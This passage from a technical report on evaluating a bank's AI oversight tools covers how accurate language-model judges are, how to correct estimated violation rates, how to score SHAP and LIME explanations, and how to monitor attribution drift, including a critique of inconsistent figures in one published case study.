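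A judge's verdict also sometimes contradicts its stated reason. For example, a judge may write that a reply fails to mention its limits and still mark it as compliant. Software can look for such contradictions without being given the correct verdict, by searching the reasons behind "compliant" verdicts for words such as "fails" or "missing". This search is crude because it also catches reasons such as "no unexplained acronyms", which describe a good reply.

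The third failure is that the models' judgments depend on the format of the instructions. When one version of the test forced the models to choose between two options, they kept choosing the first, and qwen3:1.7b's agreement on transparency dropped to about 37.5%. Letting that model reason at length beforehand made no difference. Editing the judge's instructions can therefore change its error rate as much as switching models, so the bank should repeat the accuracy test after either change.

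A judge can have any of these failures and still be consistent. Mistral's reasons supported its scores more often than any other model's, yet it agreed least with the expected answers. A judge that marked every reply as compliant would give the same verdict every time and never find a violation. Repeating a question and comparing the answers measures whether a judge is consistent (reliability). To measure whether it is right (validity), the bank needs cases with known answers.

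Dussert tried two remedies. The first, adding five worked examples per criterion to the instructions, raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the four judges. Overall agreement barely changed for qwen3:1.7b, because a 44-point gain on prompt injection offset losses on other criteria, including 30 points on human oversight. The second was to assign each criterion to the judge that had done best on it. This panel reached 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for phi4-mini alone and 61.8% for the average of all four judges. But Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the panel and to score it, which favours the panel, and its 3.5-point gain over phi4-mini could easily disappear on new cases.

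Judges may also favour replies from their own model family. Dussert cites research by Xu, Li and Jiang on hiring, which found a strong preference of this kind. In govllm's comparison on 48 prompts, no judge scored its own replies above those of the other models, and phi4-mini scored its own lower (0.895 against 0.940). A checklist may reduce the effect of preferences about style, but four models are too few to confirm this.

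### Larger judges

Larger models do better, though they still miss violations. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, tested judges on 318 artificial customer-service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance. They replaced some of the service agent's guidelines with wrong ones, so they knew which of the agent's messages broke a rule. The judges received the correct guidelines and had to say, for each message, which guideline applied and whether the agent had violated it.

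GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. GPT-4o caught 51% to 57%, and GPT-4o-mini only 15% to 27%. On messages that broke no rule, GPT-5 named the right guideline and reported no violation about 92% of the time, so its false alarm rate was at most about 8%. GPT-5 judged every message correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations, which averaged 17 turns.

These violations were harder to spot than ordinary ones, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that another judge model had missed. Models newer than GPT-5 may also do better. The most interesting result for a bank that wants to keep its data in-house is that a small model, Qwen3-8B, outperformed the leading general models after the researchers trained it on 1,400 examples from airline conversations. It also did well in the other industries. However, the same software produced the training examples and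 the test, so the model could do worse on real conversations.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten larger models with legal experts. Both groups rated 120 fictional excerpts from technical documentation from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to comply with an article of the EU AI Act. Agreement with the median expert rating, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large differences count more than small ones. Gemini's ratings were within one point of the experts' on all but seven excerpts.

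Some models were too lenient. For example, o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate by every other measure. The experts also often disagreed with each other. On one excerpt about credit scoring, two gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. The results are encouraging for a bank that wants help reviewing documents, but documents differ from live chats, where a violation may depend on what the customer said several messages earlier.

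*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows that a deployed system with a language-model judge can still fail to raise an alarm when something goes wrong. The study examined an agent that takes food and drink orders, using generated test conversations rather than real customers' chats. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, two of which the system's automatic gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

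The judge had flagged many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart contents or the order confirmation step. But the judge could score only three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's tone, and whether it personalised its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone. The scores had no effect on the gate, because the developers had set it to react only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests.

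The low catch rate therefore reflects the whole setup more than the judge's ability. A bank can avoid the same fault by giving the judge a criterion for every kind of violation the bank cares about, and by planting known violations to check that they trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also suggest showing the judge how the state of the order changes from turn to turn, since many of the defects they found were visible only across several messages.

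### Correcting the violation rate

Suppose a judge flags 500 of the bank's 10,000 replies, or 5%. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant replies that it passes. If θ is the true violation rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the violations that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

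true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimate is 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%, which is about 260 replies that broke the rules. The judge caught 208 of them and missed 52, and it also flagged 292 replies that were fine. The correction adjusts the total, but someone still has to read the 500 flagged replies to find the violations among them.

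The raw rate is too high here because violations are rare, so even if the judge wrongly flags only a small share of compliant replies, those false alarms outnumber the real violations. With these error rates, the raw rate is above the true rate when fewer than 13% of replies are violations and below it when more are.

### The human labels it needs

To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the bank needs people to label replies that the judge has also graded. The labelled violations show how many the judge catches, and the compliant replies show how often it raises false alarms. When violations are rare, the compliant replies matter more. If the specificity in the example were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the estimate would drop from 2.6% to 1.3%, and at 0.95 it would be zero.

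Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n judged replies, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled violations and labelled compliant replies. With 100 labelled violations and 400 labelled compliant replies, the 95% interval around 2.6% runs from about 0.4% to 4.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment, which moves the lower end almost to zero. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 400 compliant replies. Their rule for dividing up the labelling gives a ratio of about seven compliant replies to each violation in this case.

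That is a wide interval for 500 labels. Employees could estimate the same 2.6% to within about 1.4 points by reading 500 randomly chosen replies without the judge. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only if it is accurate enough for the task, and that the advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, and none was accurate enough. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. When violations are rare, the judge is more useful for finding individual cases among replies that nobody would otherwise read, and for tracking the rate from week to week without new labels each time.

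To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the bank's employees have to label samples of both flagged and unflagged replies, and weight the results. If they look for violations only among flagged replies, every violation they find will be one that the judge caught, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Suppose they read 200 of the 500 flagged replies and find 83 violations, then read 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and find five. Each of the 83 represents 2.5 replies and each of the five represents 9.5, so there were about 208 violations among the flagged replies and 48 among the rest. The estimated sensitivity is 208/256, or 0.81. This estimate depends heavily on the five violations in the unflagged sample, and finding two more there would lower it to 0.76.

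### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable if the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must flag real violations more often than it flags compliant replies. Barely meeting this condition isn't enough, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. A judge that calls everything compliant has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula divides by zero.

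A gate that flags nothing is just as hard to correct. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the observed rate was zero, so the formula could not produce an estimate above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a gate is no evidence of the true rate unless people also review some of the conversations.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on live traffic as on the labelled replies. If the number of violations doubles in April, the formula still works as long as they are no harder to recognise than before. But if customers start asking about a new type of loan that the judge often misunderstands, the old error rates no longer apply. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) adds that a judge may do worst on the riskiest or most widely seen content, in which case labels from a conveniently chosen set will be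 misleading. It recommends drawing the labelled items by the same random method as the main measurement.

Researchers sometimes have to assume, without testing it, that a judge's error rates stay the same on a different kind of data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Measured against human labels, the model had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs. The bank would be making a similar assumption if it replaced the model behind its assistant and kept the old error rates for the judge. It should label a fresh set of replies whenever it changes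 the assistant, the judge or the judge's instructions.

Finally, the human labels may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. They agreed on 90%, but one found 15 defects and the other nine, with only eight in common. If the bank relied on a single reader who missed a real violation, it could count the judge's correct flag as a false alarm, and the corrected rate would come out too low. Having two people label each reply and settle their differences costs more, but even a few mistakes matter because a one-point change in specificity can halve the estimate.

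## Scoring explanations of individual decisions and of a whole system

The bank checks refusal letters by comparing the reasons in each letter with the loan model's feature attributions. If the attributions misdescribe the model, a letter can pass the check and still mislead the applicant. The same problem arises with the payment model, because employees read its attributions when they decide whether to release a held payment. The bank therefore has to score the explanations themselves. Researchers have proposed several dozen measures for this, but the measures often give conflicting results, and some score a damaged explanation above an intact one.

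### One flagged payment, explained twice

Suppose the payment model gives an average payment a score of 0.05 and gives 0.90 to a €180 payment to a merchant abroad at three in the morning. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference of 0.85 among the features. It first estimates what the score would be if only some features had this payment's values and the others had values from ordinary payments. The score would be 0.40 with only the merchant's location, 0.20 with only the hour, and 0.85 with both. The amount adds 0.05 in every combination.

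The location's contribution depends on the order of the calculation. If SHAP adds the location first, the score rises by 0.35, from 0.05 to 0.40. If it adds the location after the hour, the score rises by 0.65, from 0.20 to 0.85. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so the location gets +0.50. By the same method the hour gets +0.30 and the amount +0.05, and the three contributions add up to 0.85. In general,

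φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, d is the number of features, S runs over every subset of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S have this payment's values. The choice of "ordinary payments" matters. If the bank compared this payment only with others at night, the hour would contribute almost nothing.

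A model with 30 features has about a billion subsets, so software uses shortcuts. TreeSHAP computes the exact values quickly for models that combine many decision trees, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) calls it close to a default choice for one common type of tree-based fraud model. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. A bank that needs explanations within milliseconds can train a second model to predict them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this for eight variants of SHAP. The fast model's top feature matched that of the slow calculation in 53% to 90% of cases, depending on the variant, so some live explanations will give the wrong main reason even if the underlying method is sound.

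LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works differently. It makes many copies of the payment with random changes, has the model score each one, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this formula are slopes, so they are not directly comparable with SHAP's contributions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert them with

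φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

where βⱼ is the slope, xⱼ is the payment's value and x̄ⱼ is the average value. If each extra euro adds 0.0005 to the score and the average payment is €80, an amount of €180 contributes 0.0005 × 100 = +0.05. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different numbers. For an experiment with fraud analysts, the researchers behind *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) could use SHAP with its default settings but had to adjust LIME, mainly because of this randomness.

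### Faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model treated this payment. Most tests of faithfulness neutralise some features, by giving them ordinary values, and record how the score changes. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named features)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named features)

where s(x) is the model's score. If the explanation names only the merchant's location, removing it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.65, and a high value is good. Keeping only the location gives a score of 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.50, and here a low value is good.

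A third measure, infidelity, also tests the sizes of the contributions. It averages the squared difference between the change the attributions predict and the change that occurs. SHAP gave the location +0.50, but neutralising it lowers the score by 0.65, for a squared error of 0.0225. The hour produces the same error (0.30 against 0.45) and the amount produces none, so the average over the three is 0.015. The error arises even though the SHAP values are exact, because SHAP splits the joint effect of location and hour between the two features, whereas neutralising either one removes all of it.

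Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an online payment scores 0.90 because it comes from a new device, follows a password change and buys gift cards. The new device alone would give a score of 0.40. The password change and the gift cards would each give 0.10 alone but 0.70 together, and the device with the gift cards would give 0.45. One explanation names the password change, and the other names the device:

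| Named reason | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Password change | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| New device | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The password change ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and the device ranks higher on sufficiency. The rankings can differ without either measure being faulty, because comprehensiveness shows how much the score depended on a feature, while sufficiency shows how far that feature alone would have raised it.

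Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the operator should choose a measure according to what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with the largest Shapley values. For one applicant, a short credit history and heavy use of credit might together add 4 to the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason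 to check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one can also be misleading. If the model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, and a case has both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither problem any weight.

Shanklin and colleagues are firmer about the comparison point, which they think should be an applicant close to the approval threshold. The fictional bank instead compared its refused applicant with an average one. If applicants who barely qualify have usually missed as many payments as the refused applicant, missed payments explain none of the difference between refusal and approval, and the letter should not list them.

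These choices also make the scores easy to manipulate. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that a faithfulness score depends strongly on the baseline values that replace a neutralised feature. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an evaluator can change the inputs so that one such measure reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives that method a perfect score. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, trace much of the difficulty to the lack of known correct explanations. A vendor that reports 95% faithfulness should therefore also state the measure, the baseline and how it altered the inputs.

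Selbæk and Hammer get around the missing answers in two ways. First, they try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanations. They average each feature's contributions at different values of the feature, add up the resulting curves, and compare the totals with the model's predictions on new data. On 13 real datasets, SHAP's R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.26 higher than LIME's. When they allowed one correction factor per feature, the gap shrank to 0.06 (0.82 for SHAP and 0.76 for LIME), which suggests that LIME's contributions often had the right pattern but the wrong size. The ranking also depends on the data. On artificial data with unrelated features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, a simpler method that shows the average prediction as one feature varies.

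Second, Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damage explanations, by adding noise or shuffling them, and check whether each measure still rates the original as better. Infidelity failed to distinguish a shuffled explanation from an intact one, and two measures of simplicity rated the damaged versions as better. Their own measure was one of the six tested, and its definition of quality resembles the test's, so its result deserves some caution. The failures of the others are still informative, and the bank can easily repeat the experiment. For a few hundred payments, it can shuffle the attributions among the features, and if its faithfulness score does not get worse, it should stop using that score.

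### Stability and agreement between methods

Two nearly identical payments should have nearly identical explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure this as

sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

where ε is a small change to the payment, f is the model's score, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one more euro moves the score of the €180 payment from 0.900 to 0.902 and its attributions from (0.50, 0.30, 0.05) to (0.47, 0.33, 0.052). With δ = 0.01 the sensitivity is about 3.5, and with δ = 0.001 it is about 14. A threshold for this measure therefore means nothing without the value of δ.

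A useless explanation can also easily be stable, as it would be if a program always gave the merchant's location +0.50. The least stable of the eight SHAP variants did best on two other measures. It concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, and the model regained its certainty fastest when the researchers restored features in that variant's order of importance.

Another approach is to explain the same payment with SHAP and LIME and compare the two rankings of features. Kendall's τ counts pairs:

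τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five features form ten pairs. If SHAP and LIME order eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way, Kendall's τ is 0.6. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0.

Explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the same research covered six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that practitioners widely treat as interchangeable. It adds that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and define a missing feature in the same way. Otherwise, the methods are computing different quantities, and the bank should expect different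 answers.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as adjustable during model training. If the bank rewarded its modelling team for a higher τ, the team could train the model to raise it without giving customers better reasons. Two methods can also both be wrong. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites attacks that made both LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. The framework scores each method's stability and faithfulness on the same model and data, which shows when a method does well on only one of the two.

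### Simplicity and usefulness to an employee

An employee with a minute per case cannot weigh 30 contributions. A common measure of simplicity divides the sum of the absolute contributions by the length of the attribution vector:

sparsity ratio = Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²)

For the flagged payment, the score is 0.85 / 0.585, or about 1.45. The lowest and best possible score is 1, when one feature has all the weight, and three equal contributions would give 1.73. The formula uses only the attributions, so an explanation that puts all the weight on the wrong feature also scores 1.

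The most direct way for the bank to test whether explanations are useful is to show them to some employees but not others, then compare how accurately and quickly the two groups decide. If employees decide 80% of held payments correctly without explanations and 84% with them, the odds of a correct decision rise from 4 to 5.25, an odds ratio of 1.31.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), three professional fraud analysts worked under several conditions. In one they saw only the transaction data, in another they also saw the model's score, and in others they saw an explanation as well. Without the second condition, researchers could credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the score.

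Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, ran a larger study. Its 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, with or without one of the eight SHAP variants. No variant reliably improved accuracy, but with three of them, the odds that participants reported higher confidence rose by 49% to 58%. An employee who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less willing to overrule a mistaken model.

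The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since the best odds ratio for accuracy was 1.19, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. It shows more clearly that the automatic measures did not predict what participants thought of the explanations. One variant, which represents a missing feature as zero, did best on a standard faithfulness test, but participants rated it the least clear. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although designers usually assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

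Asking experts whether they accept an explanation takes fewer resources than running an experiment, but their answers can mislead. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed, while laypeople's trust depended more on faithfulness. If the payment model relied on the last digit of the card number, a faithful explanation would reveal this, but experienced analysts might reject the explanation as absurd.

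### How TRACE scores a whole system

The measures above describe single explanations, but managers and auditors also want to know how the whole system is performing. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a way to assess this. It is a single-author preprint with one case study, a fraud model that processes 50,000 transactions a day at an unnamed company, and no one else has checked the results. Pathak has filed a provisional patent application that covers parts of the framework.

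TRACE first gives each explanation a quality score:

Q = 0.5 × EC + 0.3 × CMC + 0.2 × TS

Explanation confidence (EC) is the share of the variation in a prediction that the eight largest SHAP features account for. Cross-method consistency (CMC) is Kendall's τ between the SHAP and LIME rankings. Temporal stability (TS) is the similarity between this week's and last week's attributions for comparable transactions. If the bank's flagged payment had EC = 0.90, CMC = 0.60 and TS = 0.95, the quality of its explanation would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.19 = 0.82.

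The system score is the share of sampled decisions with a quality below 0.75. Pathak calls this the Explainability Debt Score (EDS) and computes it every week from 500 decisions, with 0.25 as the limit. Each day, a separate check covers high-risk groups, such as transactions above $10,000. It takes 100 decisions from each group, and the group passes only if all 100 have a quality of at least 0.90. A forecast fits a straight line to the weekly scores,

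EDS(t) = α + βt, which reaches the limit at t = (0.25 − α) / β

where t is the week, α is the starting level and β is the weekly rise. Finally, a governance risk score (GRS) combines the three signals:

GRS = w₁ × EDS / 0.25 + w₂ × (1 if any high-risk group fails, otherwise 0) + w₃ × max(0, β / β_alert)

When it reaches 1, the company has to send high-risk decisions to human reviewers and consider repairs.

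A good result on one component can hide a bad one on another in the quality formula, govllm's weighted totals and the audit-as-code framework's explainability index. Pathak calls low consistency between methods a governance failure regardless of confidence. But under the quality formula, if EC and TS are both 1, a decision reaches 0.75 with a τ of only 0.2. Of the 120 possible ways to rank five features, 49 agree with SHAP's ranking at least that well, so a random LIME ranking would pass about 41% of the time.

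The composite also leaves out faithfulness. EC measures how concentrated the attributions are, CMC measures agreement and TS measures stability, but none of them tests whether the model responds when a feature is neutralised. TRACE includes a monthly review by human experts, but Pathak reports no results from it. Another flaw is that each decision counts as acceptable if its best available explanation passes, so adding an explanation method can lower the EDS but never raise it, even if employees never see the new explanations.

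The daily check has the opposite problem, because it is too strict. If 1% of high-value explanations fall short, a sample of 100 will contain at least one on 63% of days. The bank would get an alarm on most days and soon need a second rule to decide which alarms to investigate.

The trigger is incomplete because Pathak never states its weights or the value of β_alert. If the weights add up to 1, the GRS can reach 1 when every signal is exactly at its limit, but a failed daily check alone adds only w₂. Pathak also wants a failed check to trigger escalation regardless of the EDS. The formula guarantees this only if w₂ is at least 1, and then the other two signals make no difference on days when the check fails. A separate rule that escalates every failed check would be simpler.

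### Testing the case study's numbers

Pathak's main claim is that the EDS predicted a failed audit six months in advance. These are the published figures:

| Week | EDS | High-value check | Stated weekly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | Pass | none |
| 13 | 0.14 | Pass | 0.003 |
| 26 | 0.17 | Pass | 0.008 |
| 39 | 0.20 | Fail | 0.008 |
| 42 | 0.19 | Fail | 0.007 |
| 52 | 0.23 | Fail | none |

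The EDS rises by 0.12 over 51 weeks, or about 0.0024 a week. The stated rate of 0.008 a week is more than three times as fast and would have taken the score to about 0.52 by week 52.

Pathak's forecast that the score will reach 0.25 at week 50 does not follow from either rate. The score was 0.17 at week 26, so a rise of 0.008 a week would bring it to 0.25 at week 36. A line with that slope would reach 0.25 at week 50 only if its starting level α were −0.15, which is impossible because α is a share of decisions. At the rate in the table, the score would reach 0.25 at about week 59, seven weeks after the audit.

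The predicted breach did not happen either. Pathak writes that the score breached the 0.25 limit in week 52, but the table shows 0.23 that week. The audit may have gone badly for other reasons, and Pathak does not give the auditors' criteria.

Sampling error is large compared with these changes. For 500 decisions chosen at random, the margin around 0.23 is

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 500) ≈ 0.04

so the true share could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.27. A rise of 0.0024 is tiny by comparison. With random samples of that size, such a slow rise would typically produce an R² of about 0.55 over the first 26 weeks, and Pathak reports 0.94.

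The claim about high-value transactions is impossible as stated. According to Pathak, transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume and accounted for 0.18 of the 0.23. Even if all of them had failed, they would have contributed only 0.12. At the reported failure rate of 62%, they would have contributed 0.07, about a third of the total instead of 78%.

The sampling method does not explain this. Each sample drew 40% of its decisions from high-risk transactions and the rest from all transactions, so about 47% of the sampled decisions would be high-value. A 62% failure rate among them would add 0.29 to the score, which is more than the entire score of 0.23. The EDS formula also counts every sampled decision equally, so with this sample it does not estimate the share of all live decisions that fail.

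Other details also conflict. The EDS for week 39 is 0.23 in the text but 0.20 in the table. Pathak calls the rise monotonic, although the score dips in week 42, and describes the 62% failure rate as "far exceeding" the threshold of 0.90. That threshold is the minimum quality for one explanation, so it is not comparable to a failure rate. The full table also lists an EC of 0.14 and a TS of 0.03 for week 1. If these were average component scores, average quality could not exceed 0.38, and most decisions would have failed. They may be failure rates, but Pathak does not define them.

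The description of the model raises further doubts. Pathak reports an accuracy of 98.46%, a precision of 96.34% and a recall of 98.95%. These figures can all be correct only if about a third of the test transactions were fraudulent, but the stated ratio of legitimate to fraudulent transactions is 49 to 1. Pathak also applied the version of SHAP designed for decision trees to part of a neural network that contains no such trees.

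The most serious conflict is between two accounts of the project's history. According to the introduction, the problem went unnoticed until the audit because nobody was measuring explanation quality. According to the methods and results, TRACE ran from the first day, issued an alert in week 26 and led to restrictions in week 42. Either Pathak calculated the scores afterwards and the study contains no real forecast, or the company had the scores all along and the story of an unexpected audit failure is wrong.

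Pathak also says that enforcement of Article 13 of the EU AI Act began on August 2, 2026, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest and do not cover financial fraud detection.

### What the design still offers

The case study does not show that TRACE can predict anything, but some of TRACE's ideas are useful anyway. One is to measure the share of poor explanations instead of the average quality. Suppose every explanation has a quality of 0.84 one week, and the next week 90% have 0.90 and 10% have 0.30. The average is still 0.84, but the share below 0.75 has risen from zero to 10%. But the share can exaggerate a small change. If every explanation slipped from 0.76 to 0.74, the share would jump from zero to 100%. The bank should therefore plot the distribution alongside the share.

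Separate results for high-risk decisions are also worth having, as long as the bank weights them correctly. Suppose 12% of its payments are large, and it samples 236 large and 264 small ones. It finds that 62% of the explanations for large payments and 5% of those for small ones fall short. Counting all 500 equally gives a failure rate of 32%. Weighting by volume gives

0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12

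or 12%. Both this figure and the 62% belong in the report, because a manager who saw only the 12% would miss the problem with large payments.

The bank can replace the quality formula with a separate minimum for each property, as the govllm framework does for its criteria. It could require that neutralising the main reason lowers a held payment's score by at least 0.20, and that repeated runs give the same two main reasons. Ramachandram and colleagues likewise recommend reporting several measures, setting thresholds and sending alerts when explanations cross them. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) offers a template for documenting each measure's assumptions and the evidence that it works, and for stating which property takes priority when measures conflict. The bank should fill in such a card before it sees the scores. It should also keep the same explanation methods, baselines and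 settings from week to week, because changing them could lower the share of poor explanations even if the explanations had not improved.

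## Watching for change in what drives a model's decisions

A bank often learns late, or never, whether its models were right. A borrower may take two years to default, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Attributions, which show how much each feature contributes to a model's outputs, are available as soon as the model makes a decision. Teams therefore watch for attribution drift, a change in these contributions over time. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes attribution drift as a possible early sign that accuracy is falling, and one that teams can detect without knowing the correct answers.

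*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before the correct answers arrive from monitoring afterwards. The bank can measure accuracy directly only after they arrive. Until then, it can compare the model's inputs, predictions and attributions with those from a reference period.

### Three things that can shift

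A common measure for such comparisons is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose that in January 50% of payments were under €20, 30% were between €20 and €100, and 20% were larger. This week the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. The three terms are 0.022, 0.008 and 0.011, so the PSI is 0.041. Identical shares give zero, and no term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. An empty bin makes the formula break down, so the bank has to merge it with a neighbour. The same formula works for fraud scores, or for the attributions of a single feature.

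Inputs, predictions and attributions do not always shift together. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, built three artificial cases to show this, with 50,000 samples before and after each change:

| Change | Each input on its own | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.2 | No shift | Shift | Shift |
| A feature that is irrelevant to the outcome rises by 1 | Shift | No shift | No shift |
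| Two features that the model adds together exchange ranges | Shift | No shift | Shift |

In the correlation case, the outcome is roughly the product of the two features, x₁x₂. SHAP splits this product evenly, so each feature gets about x₁x₂/2, the average of which rises from 0 to 0.1. Mougan and colleagues compared the distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They found no significant change in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but a clear change in the attributions (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

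The table also shows that in both cases where the attributions shifted, either the inputs or the predictions shifted too, so a bank monitoring both would have noticed the change without the attributions. The attributions did provide a single measure that changed when the model used its inputs differently and stayed the same when an irrelevant feature shifted.

### SageMaker's ranking comparison

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, the commercial service that Nigenda and colleagues describe, compares rankings of features. It combines the attributions from many decisions into one global value per feature, ranks the features by that value in the training data and in the live data, and computes the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

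NDCG = [ Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the feature in place i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The logarithm gives the top places more weight. A score of 1 means the ranking has not changed, and the service raises an alert when the score is below 0.9.

Suppose the merchant's location, the hour and the amount had attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in training, and the live ranking is the reverse. The denominator is 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789, and the numerator is 0.2/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.5/2 = 0.639. The NDCG is 0.639/0.789, or about 0.81, so the bank gets an alert. If only the location and the hour had changed places, the score would be 0.91 and the bank would get no alert, even though the most influential feature had changed.

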